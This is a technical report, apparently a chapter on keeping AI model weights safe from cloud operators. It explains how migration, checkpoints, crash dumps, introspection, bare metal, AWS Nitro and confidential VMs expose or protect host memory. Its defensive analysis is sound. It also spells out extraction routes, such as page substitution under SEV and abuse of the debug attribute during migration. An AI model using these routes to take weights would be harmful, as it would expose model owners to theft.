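GPUs make migration and suspension harder. When the operator assigns a whole GPU to a guest, the guest's driver controls it directly, and the hypervisor has no general way to save the state inside the chip. The GPU also writes to the guest's memory by DMA, and the usual tracking of changed pages can miss those writes. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, which would take about 51 seconds to send at 12.5 GB per second. If the platform could not track changes in that memory, the guest would have to stay paused for the whole transfer.

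Google Cloud stops machines with GPUs for host maintenance instead of migrating them. According to its documentation in August 2026, most GPU machines get 60 minutes' notice, but the A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra series get only 10. Google Cloud schedules host maintenance about every two weeks, and tenants of some series, such as A3, can find out about it more than an hour ahead. Google Cloud saves nothing from the machine's memory, so the tenant's program has to save its progress before the stop and load the weights again afterwards.

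According to Azure's documentation for China, the N series, which has GPUs, is not eligible for live migration. Microsoft's global documentation also excludes the N series from maintenance that preserves memory, which would rule out the update that restarts the host while the guest is suspended.

Oracle (2025) lists GPU virtual machines among those it can move by "reboot migration", in which it stops the machine, moves it to a healthy host and restarts it. Oracle's *Infrastructure Maintenance* states that Oracle uses live migration first on any virtual machine that supports it. Oracle's console shows tenants whether each machine supports live migration and lists any incompatible settings. Nebius, a cloud company that specializes in AI, asks tenants to stop and start their virtual machines themselves when maintenance is due.

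The position at AWS is less clear. Frame, a virtual desktop service that runs on several clouds, tells its customers that AWS cannot hibernate machines with GPUs, but this is weak evidence because it comes from another company and may be out of date. Hibernation is also separate from live migration, so a tenant would need to ask AWS about both.

Where an operator stops GPU machines, the tenant has two fewer routine copies of memory to worry about. But these rules cover only the services the operator offers. They do not limit the hypervisor, so an operator that never migrates GPU machines can still read their host memory in the ways already described.

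The rules also don't cover the ordinary machines that support a GPU job. A job may use a machine without a GPU to convert the weights to another format, hold a copy for faster loading, or store the key that decrypts them. The operator can migrate such a machine like any other. On Google Cloud, the tenant can prevent this by setting the machine's maintenance policy to stop the machine instead of live migrating it. On Azure, a tenant that rents a dedicated host can control when maintenance takes place.

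### Virtual GPUs

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, vGPU, puts a manager on the host between the hypervisor and the GPU. The manager can give a guest part or all of a GPU and can save the GPU's state. NVIDIA's *Live Migration* lists support for moving such guests on VMware vSphere and on KVM under Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Ubuntu. The two hosts must have closely matching GPUs. For example, a guest cannot move between an H100 and an H200, or between the 80 GB and 94 GB versions of a board.

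The software can also suspend these guests. According to NVIDIA's *Suspend-Resume*, the host saves the virtual machine's entire state to disk, including its GPU state. NVIDIA suggests suspending guests to maintain the host, to free GPUs from less important work, and to keep a known state for development and testing.

This arrangement exposes weights more than any other covered here. The saved file would contain the weights even if the tenant had used direct loading to keep them out of host memory, and they would be in plaintext unless the host or its storage encrypted the file. A recording of the network traffic from an unencrypted live migration would also contain them.

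A tenant should therefore find out which kind of GPU it has. Running `nvidia-smi -q` in the guest shows the GPU's virtualization mode, which distinguishes a virtual GPU from one that the operator has assigned directly ("pass-through"). If the GPU is virtual, the tenant should ask whether the operator has enabled migration and suspension, and where the saved files go. The command gets its information through drivers that depend on the host, so its output is reliable only if the operator is honest.

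### Checkpointing a single GPU program

Tools can also save a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. On Linux, NVIDIA's command-line tool `cuda-checkpoint` handles the GPU part. It blocks new calls that would change the GPU's state, waits for work already under way to finish, copies the program's GPU memory into host memory, and releases the GPU. Another tool, often the open-source CRIU, can then write the program to disk, including the copied GPU memory. To restore the program, the tools reverse these steps.

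As with Dynamo's saved programs, this puts one copy of the weights in host memory and another on disk. The copy in host memory stays there while the program is suspended. A tenant that only wants to free a GPU for an hour may not realize that it has moved the whole model to memory that the hypervisor can read.

Who can use these tools depends on how the tenant rents the GPU. If the tenant rents a virtual machine, the tools run inside it and need suitable rights there, so an operator without a login cannot simply run them from the host. If the tenant rents a container (an isolated group of programs that shares its host's operating system), the operator administers that operating system and can checkpoint the tenant's program from outside the container. A managed service that runs its own software in the tenant's virtual machine may also be able to checkpoint the program.

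A tenant that makes its own checkpoints has more control over them than over a hypervisor's memory snapshot. It can encrypt the files with its own key before they leave the guest, and delete them when it no longer needs them. It can also leave the weights out of the checkpoint, as Dynamo does when a separate process owns them, and reload them from an encrypted model file when the program restarts.

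## Crash dumps, debugging tools and memory introspection

Operating systems, hypervisors and GPU drivers can all save memory to a file so that engineers investigating a failure can see what was in memory at the time. A crash dump can contain a model's weights even if nobody has migrated, suspended or snapshotted the machine. The table covers a tenant that rents a virtual machine on a Linux host with KVM and QEMU.

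| Dump | What starts it | What it can contain | Where it usually goes | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process core dump | A program in the guest crashes | That program's memory | Guest's disk | Tenant |
| GPU core dump | A GPU error, or a user's request | GPU memory | The program's working directory | Tenant |
| Guest kernel dump | The guest's kernel crashes | All the guest's memory | Guest's disk or another machine | Tenant |
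| QEMU core dump | The guest's QEMU program crashes | All the guest's memory | Host's disk | Operator |
| Guest dump made by the host | An administrator or an automatic rule | All the guest's memory | Host's storage | Operator |
| Host kernel dump | The host's kernel crashes | The memory of every guest | Host's disk or another machine | Operator |
| Vendor bug report | An engineer investigates a fault | Logs, GPU status and register values | The operator or the GPU's maker | Whoever runs the tool |

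### Dumps inside the guest

When a program crashes, Linux can write the program's memory to a core dump. If the program serves a model, the dump normally includes the framework's copy of the weights. By default, Linux leaves out memory-mapped files, so weights read directly from a mapped file are usually not included.

Linux can also pass the dump to another program instead of writing it to a file. According to Ubuntu's manual, that program runs as root. It may store the dump or send it to a crash-reporting service that the tenant has forgotten about.

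The usual way to prevent core dumps is to set their maximum size to zero. The kernel doesn't enforce this limit when it passes the dump to another program, so the tenant has to configure that program too. A serving program can also mark itself as "not dumpable", which prevents the dump in both cases and stops ordinary users from attaching a debugger. If the tenant needs core dumps for debugging, the program can exclude only the memory that holds the weights, using the `MADV_DONTDUMP` flag described in *core(5)*, the Linux manual page on core dumps.

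If the tenant rents a container instead of a virtual machine, the operator's settings determine where the dump goes. The tenant can still have its program mark itself as not dumpable.

A guest kernel dump covers the whole guest. A crashed kernel can't reliably save its own memory, so Linux keeps a second, smaller kernel in a reserved area. When the first kernel crashes, the second one starts and reads the memory that the first was using. A tool called makedumpfile then copies this memory to a file. It can leave out several types of page, each of which has a number:

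| Value | Pages left out | Weights this removes from the dump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pages filled with zeros | None |
| 2 | Part of the file cache | Some weight files in the page cache |
| 4 | All of the file cache | All weight files in the page cache |
| 8 | Memory of ordinary programs | The loader's and framework's copies |
| 16 | Free memory | Bytes left from copies that a program has released |

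The administrator sets the dump level by adding up the values for the types of pages to leave out. Level 31, which Launchpad's *MAKEDUMPFILE* (2008) uses in an example, leaves out all of these types. Some weights may still remain in the dump, because Linux may treat memory that the GPU driver allocated for transfers as kernel memory. A tenant that doesn't need kernel dumps can turn them off by not reserving memory for the second kernel.

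### GPU core dumps and debuggers

None of these dumps contains the memory of a separate GPU, but NVIDIA's driver can write its own core dump when code on the GPU causes an error. According to *CUDA-GDB*, the manual for NVIDIA's GPU debugger, this feature is off by default, and a developer turns it on with the environment variable `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION`. By default, the dump includes every memory region that the driver can access, and the program's host memory goes into a second dump.

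*CUDA Core Dump* (You, 2025) explains how developers of the serving program vLLM use these files. It recommends settings that leave out GPU memory, because a full dump from a large model runs to hundreds of gigabytes, which is impractical. It also suggests saving dumps to persistent storage, because a container's own files disappear when the job fails. A developer who follows only the second suggestion will save the complete weights to storage that outlives the job and may be open to other teams.

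Kaichao You advises against enabling GPU core dumps in production because they slow the GPU down. A tenant with weights to protect should turn them off explicitly, since a library can enable them from inside the program. Setting `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION` to 0 before CUDA starts should be enough, because NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* says that environment variables set before then permanently override changes made by the program. A separate variable, `CUDA_ENABLE_USER_TRIGGERED_COREDUMP`, lets a user request a dump from a running program. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* uses it to investigate jobs that hang. It is also off by default and should stay off in production.

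NVIDIA's debugger manual describes the setting `skip_global_memory` as excluding the GPU's global memory, where weights are normally stored, but another NVIDIA manual describes it as excluding only global data that belongs to no running context. A tenant that relies on this setting should make a test dump with a model of known size. If the file is much smaller than the model, the weights are not in it.

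A debugger can also read GPU memory without making a dump, which is how Oygenblik and colleagues got their GPU images. According to NVIDIA's manual, some Linux distributions stop a debugger from attaching to a running program unless the user is root or an administrator has relaxed the `ptrace_scope` security setting. Developers sometimes relax it on a test machine, and the change can end up in the production image.

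The operator also has some control over GPU core dumps. They work on a virtual GPU only if someone has enabled debugging support for it. In confidential GPU mode, they work only if the GPU is in devtools mode, a setting for developers.

### Dumps that the operator makes

If the QEMU process running a guest crashes, its core dump can contain all of the guest's memory, because that memory is part of QEMU's own. Kernel developers discussed this on the Linux Kernel Mailing List in *qemu core dump and filtering guest pages* (2012). They were concerned that the guest's pages made the file very large, even though engineers seldom needed them.

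QEMU gained an option to leave the guest's memory out of crash dumps, but still included it by default. Many operators manage QEMU through libvirt, a tool for administering virtual machines. According to its configuration file, libvirt leaves guest memory out by default on Linux, but the operator can force QEMU to include it. Whether a dump contains guest memory therefore depends on how the operator starts QEMU, which a tenant can find out only by asking.

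An administrator can also order a dump of a guest that is still running, usually because it has stopped responding. libvirt has a command for this, and can be configured to make a dump automatically whenever a guest reports a kernel crash. The file contains much the same data as a memory snapshot, in a format that suits debugging tools. The tenant cannot prevent these dumps by turning off dumps inside the guest. QEMU also has a built-in debugging server, through which an administrator can stop the guest and read its memory and registers without making a file.

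### A host that fails with 140 GB of weights in memory

If the host's kernel crashes, makedumpfile works the same way on the host as it does in a guest. It has no category for guest pages. Guest memory belongs to QEMU, so it usually counts as ordinary program memory, and value 8 excludes it. If the operator backs guest memory with a file, Linux may count it as file cache instead, and the operator also needs value 4 to exclude it.

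Suppose a host with 1,000 GB of memory crashes while one of its guests holds the 140 GB model from the earlier examples.

| Memory on the host | Full dump | Dump at level 31 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 140 GB | 0 |
| The rest of that guest | 260 GB | 0 |
| Other guests | 500 GB | 0 |
| The host's programs and file cache | 30 GB | 0 |
| Free memory | 50 GB | 0 |
| The host's kernel | 20 GB | 20 GB |
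| Total | 1,000 GB | 20 GB |

At 2 GB per second, the full dump takes more than eight minutes to write and the filtered one takes 10 seconds. The server can't resume service until the dump is complete, so the operator has its own reason to filter.

The full dump would also contain weights that the guest had already freed, because those pages are still allocated to QEMU on the host. If the guest were a confidential VM with its debug attribute off, the dump would contain no readable copy of its private memory.

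The filtered dump is much safer but may still contain some sensitive data. The host's kernel handles data moving to and from the guest's virtual disks and network cards, so a crash during loading could leave fragments of an unencrypted weight file in the kernel's buffers. The kernel also stores the guest's registers when the guest isn't running, and these might hold part of an encryption key. Neither would give a thief the model, though a key could decrypt an encrypted copy of it.

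The second kernel saves the dump on the host's disk or, as ManKier's *makedumpfile* describes, sends it to another machine over SSH. An engineer on the operator's kernel team then copies it to a computer with the right debugging tools. If the fault seems to be in a supplier's driver or hypervisor, the engineer may attach the dump to a support case, and someone at the supplier downloads it. This leaves up to four copies, and each remains until someone deletes it.

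Anyone who can open a copy of a full dump can read the weights. Most of these people have no access to the hypervisor, and some don't work for the operator. An engineer can use makedumpfile to filter an existing dump before sending it to a supplier, which ManKier recommends to make the file smaller. This protects the supplier's copy, but the earlier copies still contain the weights. Filtering when the host crashes is better because the weights are then never written to disk.

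A tenant can ask the operator which dump level it uses, where dumps go, how long it keeps them and whether suppliers receive them. The tenant should also ask what happens when makedumpfile fails, since a script may then save an unfiltered copy so that engineers still have a dump to analyse.

### Bug reports for the GPU's maker

Operators often need NVIDIA's help with GPU faults, and NVIDIA has its own tools for collecting evidence. The most common is a script that gathers system and driver information into one compressed log file. Debian's *nvidia-bug-report.sh* says that the user needs root access to run the script, and can then email the file to NVIDIA or post it on a public forum. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* explains that on those GPUs the report can also include internal register values, the state of the links between GPUs, and raw diagnostic data.

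In a virtual machine, the tenant runs this script itself. An operator can use another tool, nvdebug, without logging in to the guest. NVIDIA's *Overview* says that nvdebug collects data through the server's management controller, a small separate computer that works even when the main operating system doesn't. The tool can also collect debug dumps from the GPUs. According to *Logs for troubleshooting*, the GPU cloud Nscale asks for both an nvdebug bundle and the script's output when a customer opens a support ticket.

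These reports are probably a much smaller risk than a core dump. Google Cloud says one takes about two minutes to generate, and NVIDIA's *Document History* records that nvdebug splits archives at 200 MB. A 140 GB model would fill 700 files of that size, which someone would surely notice. But raw diagnostic data could include small pieces of memory, and logs may reveal file names, model names and the addresses of other servers. A tenant should check a report's size and contents before sending it, and should not post it on a public forum.

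### The Storm-0558 signing key

In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The group, which American investigators link to China, had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge login tokens.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) describes how the Storm-0558 group could have obtained a signing key. A signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump. Microsoft's software should have removed the key from the dump, but a timing error left it in. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. A scan for credentials missed the key, and the group later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft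 called this the most probable route, though it no longer had logs that could show the theft.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an American government inquiry, found that Microsoft had no evidence that the key was ever in a crash dump or that anyone stole it from one. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until 12 March 2024. The Board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

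The case is therefore evidence of where crash dumps were allowed to go, not an example of a secret stolen from one, although people still cite it that way. In its correction, Microsoft stated that its rules did not prohibit staff from moving dumps out of the signing environment in 2021, and that they now do. Microsoft, one of the world's largest operators, had let dumps from a highly restricted system move to a network where staff read email and browsed the web.

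Microsoft has also acknowledged limitations in its credential scanning. Such scans look for passwords and keys, so they would be even less useful for detecting model weights, which resemble neither. An operator could detect weights more easily by file size. The missing logs also matter to tenants, because the operator may have no record that someone copied a dump two years ago.

### Memory introspection

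Introspection gives the operator the same data without crashing the guest or writing a dump file. LibVMI, an open-source introspection library, can read a running guest's memory by physical address, virtual address or the name of an item in the guest's kernel. It can also read saved memory snapshots. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *LibVMI*, the library works with Xen and KVM, and can write to memory, read processor registers and pause the guest.

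To read an item in the kernel, such a tool has to translate its address. On an ordinary x86 server with four levels of page tables, this works as follows:

1. The tool looks up the item's guest virtual address in a file that describes the guest's version of the kernel.
2. It reads a processor register, CR3, which contains the guest physical address of the top page table.
3. It splits the virtual address into four 9-bit numbers and a 12-bit remainder. The first number selects an entry in the top table, which gives the location of the next table, and so on. The fourth entry gives the guest physical address of the page.
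4. It drops the last 12 bits of that address to get the page's frame number. In an example from Docs.rs, a site for software documentation, the address 0x1aa000 becomes frame 0x1aa.
5. The hypervisor supplies the host page for that frame. The tool reads it, using the 12-bit remainder to find the right byte.

One lookup thus takes four page-table reads and one data read. Tools cache recent translations to avoid repeating this work for every byte. To read a program's memory, a tool first finds the program in the kernel's process list, then uses the program's own page tables.

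An introspection tool still has to interpret the bytes it reads, so it needs to know how the guest's kernel arranges its data, which a kernel update can change. *An Introduction to Virtual Machine Introspection Using LibVMI* (Payne, 2014) lists this "semantic gap" among the hard problems of introspection, along with performance and support for different platforms. The gap doesn't protect a model's weights, because software such as AiP can find a model in a raw memory image.

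Operators have legitimate reasons to use introspection. Malware that takes over a guest can turn off security software inside it but can't easily reach a monitor on the host. Investigators can examine a compromised guest without alerting the intruder or changing the evidence. The security company Bitdefender developed introspection technology for Xen and released a library for it, according to Xen Project's *The Bitdefender virtual machine introspection library is now on GitHub*.

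Some kinds of introspection have effects that a guest could measure. If the tool pauses the guest, time passes that the guest's programs can't account for. On Xen, LibVMI can also request a notification each time the guest uses a certain page, which slows those accesses. Bitdefender has described its method as "zero-footprint", but that was the title of a conference talk, not a test result.

A guest can't draw a firm conclusion from such delays. Live migration and a busy host also cause them, and the hypervisor controls the clocks the guest would use to measure them. The guest also can't rule out introspection when there are no delays, because an ordinary read of memory doesn't cause any.

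A tenant of an ordinary virtual machine can't switch introspection off. The tenant can ask whether the operator scans guests from the host, which staff or outside companies can use the scanner, and whether the scanner saves any memory it reads. A scanner that uploads suspicious pages to a security vendor would create another copy of them outside the operator's control.

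## Choosing what stands between the host and guest memory

The tenant of an ordinary virtual machine can't switch off the operator's snapshots, dumps or introspection, but it can rent a different kind of machine. A bare metal server has no hypervisor, though the tenant still has to trust the operator's hardware and firmware. Some operators have built hypervisors that give their own staff no way to read guest memory, but the tenant then has to trust the operator's software as well. In a confidential VM, the processor keeps the guest's private memory from the host, so the tenant mainly has to trust the company that made the processor.

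### Bare metal

On a bare metal server, the tenant's operating system runs directly on the processor. *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, explains that AWS made its hypervisor optional so that it could rent out such servers. VMware, for example, could then run its own hypervisor on AWS's machines.

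When no host software runs beneath the tenant's system, the operator has no tool to migrate, suspend, snapshot or introspect it. There is also no host kernel that could crash and dump the tenant's memory. The tenant fills in the IOMMU's tables itself, so it can limit which memory each network card and GPU can reach.

The operator still controls other parts of the server. One is the management controller, a small separate computer that NVIDIA's nvdebug uses to collect data. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the operator controls the management controller's firmware. An operator can usually use this controller to restart the server from a disk image the operator supplies. Memory may keep its contents through a quick restart, so software on that image could read weights left there unless the server's firmware clears the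 memory first.

The server's main firmware runs before the tenant's operating system loads. On x86 servers, part of it stays active in system management mode, which has more privileges than the operating system. Code in this mode can normally read the tenant's memory, and the tenant's system has no reliable way to detect this.

Operators may also install their own cards. AWS (2024) says its Nitro Cards control the overall system and handle input and output, independently of the main board with its CPUs and memory. The tenant's network and disk traffic passes through these cards, whose software AWS controls. A separate Nitro Security Chip protects the server's firmware, and AWS states that the hardware blocks all writes to the firmware's storage. This prevents a tenant from leaving altered firmware for the next tenant, but AWS still chooses the firmware.

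Bare metal therefore protects well against other tenants, flaws in a hypervisor and the routine copying that hypervisors do. It protects much less against an operator willing to misuse the server's firmware or management controller. The tenant has to rent the whole server, although a job that needs all eight of its GPUs would do that anyway.

### AWS's restricted hypervisor

Older versions of AWS's service ran on Xen, which uses a privileged virtual machine called Dom0 to manage the guests and their devices. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* describes how the company gradually moved Dom0's work onto separate processors. Since the C5 instance type of 2017, Nitro machines have had no Dom0, and their main processor runs only a small hypervisor based on KVM.

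This design makes it harder to read a guest's memory, partly because the hypervisor has few functions. AWS says it has no shell, SSH server, network stack or general file system. It receives commands such as "start" and "stop" from a controller card, divides up memory and processor cores, and assigns devices. An employee therefore can't log in and run an introspection tool.

AWS's Nitro hypervisor doesn't keep guest memory in its own address space, as QEMU and the kernel do on an ordinary Linux host. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* credits this separation with making Nitro immune to L1 Terminal Fault, a processor flaw that forced other companies to rework their hypervisors. AWS assigns memory to most instances for their whole lifetime and never merges identical pages from different guests. But it may swap out the memory of its cheaper "burstable" instances, which makes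 them a poor choice for converting weights or storing keys.

AWS claims that nobody, whatever their privileges, can log in to a Nitro host or access an instance's memory. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands, none of which returns customer data. Because of this restriction, AWS's engineers can't debug the production server when a subtle fault occurs, and have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate hardware. That makes the claim more believable, since an operator with secret access to memory would have less need for this arrangement, but it doesn't prove the claim.

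### What AWS has proved about isolation

AWS has since put a smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, between the hypervisor and the guests. It controls the second set of page tables, which translate guest physical addresses to real memory. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the rest of the hypervisor can reach a guest's memory, registers and devices only through the engine's small set of commands. Even a serious flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor should therefore not expose a guest's weights.

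AWS's researchers wrote a mathematical model of the engine and used a proof checker, Isabelle/HOL, to verify it. The confidentiality property, as described by Mulligan (2025) in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, is roughly that if two states of the system differ only in one guest's private data, nobody outside that guest can tell them apart, whatever operations follow, except through information the guest is allowed to release. The model and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, gives 330,000.

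These proofs are much stronger evidence than testing, which covers only the cases someone has thought to test. But they assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. Saidi says the proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and that AWS plans to extend them to other parts of the engine. The engine runs only on instances with AWS's Graviton5 processors, so a tenant should check whether the GPU machine it wants has one.

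An outside review also gives some support to the wider Nitro design. Redford (2023) states in *Public Report* that AWS engaged the security company NCC Group in late 2022 to review Nitro's architecture and AWS's security claims about it. According to Wilson, NCC Group affirmed all of the claims. However, a design review doesn't show which software is running on a particular server today. AWS can also update that software in the background while customers' machines run, so tenants have to trust later versions as well.

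Wilson adds that AWS's service terms include the restriction on operator access. This gives a tenant a legal claim if AWS violates it. Nitro should protect well against a dishonest employee, and it leaves an intruder with few tools. It's weaker if a government orders AWS to change its software, because the tenant can't block the change.

### Linux guests outside the direct map

The patches that Kalyazin posted may eventually give operators who use ordinary Linux part of this protection. One patch, by Roy (2026), adds a setting that removes a guest's pages from the kernel's direct map when the host prepares them. The kernel restores the mapping only when it frees the pages. In an earlier version of the work, Roy estimated that removing the mapping would counter roughly 60% of speculative-execution flaws. LWN notes that the removal would also help on the many systems without encrypted guest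 memory.

Removing guest memory from the kernel's map is difficult because KVM itself sometimes needs to read and write that memory, for example to emulate an instruction. In July 2026, Stoakes (2026) and other developers were still discussing how the kernel could fill a page with zeros when the page was no longer in its map. Even when the work is complete, the operator will decide whether to use it, and it won't stop a hostile host.

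### A separate key for each machine

Memory encryption doesn't by itself keep the host out of guest memory. If the whole server uses one key, the memory controller decrypts the data for any software on the processor that has mapped the page, including the hypervisor. Operators sometimes advertise encrypted memory on machines that are not confidential VMs. AWS, for example, says it always encrypts instance memory on newer processors, starting with Graviton2, AMD's Milan and Intel's Ice Lake, and presents this as a defence against physical attacks on the memory hardware.

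Each confidential VM has its own encryption key, which the host can't use. AMD introduced this with Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). When a guest starts, a small security processor on the AMD chip generates a random key and loads it into the memory controller. The hypervisor never receives the key. Each guest has a number that the processor uses to select the right key when that guest runs.

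The guest uses its page tables to mark each page of memory as private or shared. The processor encrypts private pages with the guest's key. It doesn't use that key when the hypervisor reads a private page, so the hypervisor gets ciphertext.

AMD has released three versions, and a tenant needs to know which one it is renting:

| What the host can do | SEV | SEV-ES | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private memory | Ciphertext only | Ciphertext only | Ciphertext, or a fixed value on some newer processors |
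| Read the guest's registers when it stops | Yes | Only values that the guest passes on | Only values that the guest passes on |
| Change the saved registers | Yes | No | No |
| Overwrite private memory or restore an old copy of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Substitute one private page for another | Yes | Yes | No, the guest's access fails |

Programs load weights and encryption keys into registers, and with plain SEV, a host that stops the guest at the right moment can read them in plaintext. SEV-ES ("encrypted state") encrypts the saved registers and checks that nobody has altered them.

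A host that can only change ciphertext may still be able to get plaintext. Suppose a program in the guest is about to send a public file over the network. If the host replaces a page of that file with a page of weights, the program reads the weights with the guest's own key and sends them out. SEV and SEV-ES don't prevent this, so neither is adequate for a tenant who distrusts the operator.

### AMD's page ownership table

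SEV-SNP ("secure nested paging") prevents the substitution with a table that records who owns each page of physical memory. AMD calls it the reverse map table. Assigning a page works like this:

1. The hypervisor assigns a physical page to a guest. The table records the guest's number and the guest physical address at which the page should appear.
2. The guest validates the page, which sets a flag in the table. A careful guest validates each address only once.
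3. When the guest uses an address, the processor translates it with the hypervisor's nested tables, then checks the result against the ownership table. The owner and the address must both match, and the guest must have validated the page.
4. If the hypervisor tries to write to a page that belongs to the guest, the processor blocks the write and reports a fault.

The hypervisor still manages the nested page tables, but it can no longer use a false entry to make the guest use the wrong data. If the entry maps a guest address to another of the guest's pages, the address recorded for that page doesn't match. If the entry maps it to a new page, the guest hasn't validated that page. In both cases, the guest gets an error.

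The table has a 16-byte entry for each 4 KiB page. A server with 1,000 GB of memory has about 244 million pages, so the table takes up 3.9 GB, or 0.4% of the memory.

### Intel's TDX module

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) achieve much the same result with more software. To control a confidential VM, which TDX calls a trust domain, the host has to call the TDX module, a program signed by Intel that runs in a processor mode and memory area closed to the host. Aktas and colleagues describe the module as essentially a second hypervisor between the guest and the ordinary hypervisor.

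The memory controller has many keys, and each memory request carries a key number in the upper bits of the physical address. Some numbers are for ordinary use, and the rest are for TDX. The processor prevents the host from using a TDX number. If a server has 64 key numbers and 32 are for TDX, the TDX module needs one for itself, which leaves 31 for confidential VMs.

The hypervisor decides which physical pages to offer, as it does for an ordinary guest. The module keeps its own table of the owner and type of each page, and checks this table before accepting a page. It also keeps the guest's page tables for private memory, which Intel calls the secure extended page tables. The module encrypts these page tables, and only the module can change them. It lets each private page appear at only one guest address.

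For shared memory, the hypervisor keeps a separate set of page tables. One bit in the guest physical address determines which set the processor uses. When the guest uses a shared page, the processor does not use the guest's private key, so both the guest and the hypervisor can read the contents. The shared tables give no security guarantee, and a guest has to treat anything it reads through them as possibly false.

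TDX also detects changes to private memory. In one mode, the memory controller stores a 28-bit check code for each small block of data. About one in 268 million random changes would pass this check. In the other, a single bit shows whether the block belongs to TDX. In both modes, if the host overwrites a private page, the guest's next read of it causes an error that ends the guest.

### How far to trust the module

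Google has reviewed TDX twice. In the first review, Aktas and colleagues examined 81 possible ways to attack it and confirmed 10 security problems. The worst would have let a hostile host run its own code in the processor mode that sets up TDX. Intel fixed all 10 before releasing the processors. The reviewers didn't have access to MCHECK, a component that verifies the server's configuration before TDX starts, because Intel encrypts it and doesn't publish its source code.

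In the second review, Swidowski and colleagues found that version 1.5 of the module had 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0, largely for migration and for running virtual machines inside a guest. They found five vulnerabilities. One let a hostile host take full control of a guest, and the other four leaked the module's own memory.

Google sells confidential VMs, so it has a reason to present them favorably, but these reviews reported serious flaws in a product it depends on. They show that a tenant has to keep checking the module's version, because a version with no known flaws last year may have one today. AMD's customers similarly depend on the firmware of AMD's security processor.

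### Three attempts to get the weights

The guest in the earlier example has 400 GB of memory, including 140 GB of weights, with a page of those weights at guest physical address 5 GiB. It's now a confidential VM with its debug attribute off.

An administrator first tries to read the page from the host. On an ordinary machine, the page would be in QEMU's address space at A + 1 GiB. For SEV-SNP and TDX guests, Linux takes private pages from a separate pool that QEMU doesn't map, so the weights aren't there. The host's kernel can try the page's physical address instead. On SEV-SNP, this returns ciphertext, or a fixed value if the processor has ciphertext hiding. On TDX, the read completes only if the kernel uses a key number other than the guest's, and it returns zeros or meaningless bytes.

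The host can't use a GPU or network card to reach a guest's private memory. On TDX, the IOMMU discards any device request for that memory, whatever the host has put in the IOMMU's tables.

The administrator then orders a dump of the running guest. The software may reject the command, or it may write a file in which the private pages are blank or encrypted. The encryption key never leaves the processor, which discards it when the guest stops, so the administrator can't decrypt the file later. The file would still contain the shared pages in plaintext.

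An introspection tool fails early, when it tries to read the guest's page tables starting from the address in the CR3 register. On plain SEV, the tool can read CR3, but the page table it points to is encrypted. On SEV-ES, SEV-SNP and TDX, the tool can't read CR3 either. The host may still observe some guest activity, such as which pages the guest uses, and attacks that exploit this require separate defences.

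### What a confidential VM leaves open

**Shared buffers.** Disks and network cards that the host emulates can't read private memory, so the guest copies outgoing data into a shared buffer and incoming data out of it. By default, Linux sets aside 6% of a confidential VM's memory for this, up to about 1 GB, so the 400 GB guest would have a 1 GB buffer. If the guest loads a 140 GB weight file from an ordinary virtual disk, the whole file passes through that buffer, and the host can copy each part as it arrives.

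The tenant can prevent this by encrypting the file before uploading it and decrypting it only in private memory. Encrypted network connections protect data in the same way if they end inside the guest. Confidential GPU mode has its own protection for traffic to the GPU.

When a guest's kernel or program writes a crash dump, it reads its memory with the right key. The processor handles the dump like any other file, so the weights leave private memory in plaintext. The operator can read the dump unless the guest's disk is encrypted with a key that the tenant controls. The operator may also be able to cause such a dump, since the host can make a guest fail.

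The earlier precautions against dumps, swap and hibernation therefore still apply. The tenant should also remove any agent the operator has installed in the guest, unless the tenant both needs and trusts it. Such an agent runs inside the protected guest, and if it has administrator rights, it could read the weights and send them out.

**The debug attribute.** AMD and Intel both allow a confidential VM to start with debugging enabled, so that developers can inspect one that doesn't work. The host can then have AMD's security processor decrypt private pages, or call Intel's TDX module to read and write all the guest's memory and processor state. Aktas and colleagues advise owners not to trust a TDX guest that has debugging enabled.

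The host creates the guest and supplies its settings, so the tenant has to check the attestation report to confirm that debugging is off. Normally the setting can't change after the guest starts. If someone unlocks hardware debugging on an Intel processor, the processor clears its production keys, and the signature on the report becomes invalid.

The most serious flaw that Swidowski and colleagues found broke this rule. A hostile host receiving a migrating guest could turn on the debug attribute partway through the transfer, after the tenant had already checked the guest and sent its secrets. The operator could use a single server as both source and destination. Intel fixed the flaw in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. The flaw affects only guests that permit migration, so Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check that theirs don't until the operator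 has installed the fix.

**Denial of service.** Intel excludes availability from TDX's security goals because the host can always stop the guest. The host can also end a TDX guest by overwriting one of its private pages. A training job would then lose its work since the last checkpoint, but the host's operator would not get the weights.

### Comparing the choices

For a tenant who wants to keep weights from the operator, a confidential VM with SEV-SNP or TDX is the best of these options. It's the only one in which the processor blocks the host's access, rather than the operator's policy or software, and confidential GPU mode requires it. Bare metal or Nitro may be enough for a tenant who trusts the company but worries about its other customers, routine copies or individual employees. A tenant can sometimes combine these options, since AWS also offers instances with SEV-SNP.

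The table covers only host memory and shows how the operator's functions affect each choice. The Nitro column relies on AWS's own account of its design, and the last column assumes SEV-SNP or TDX with debugging off.

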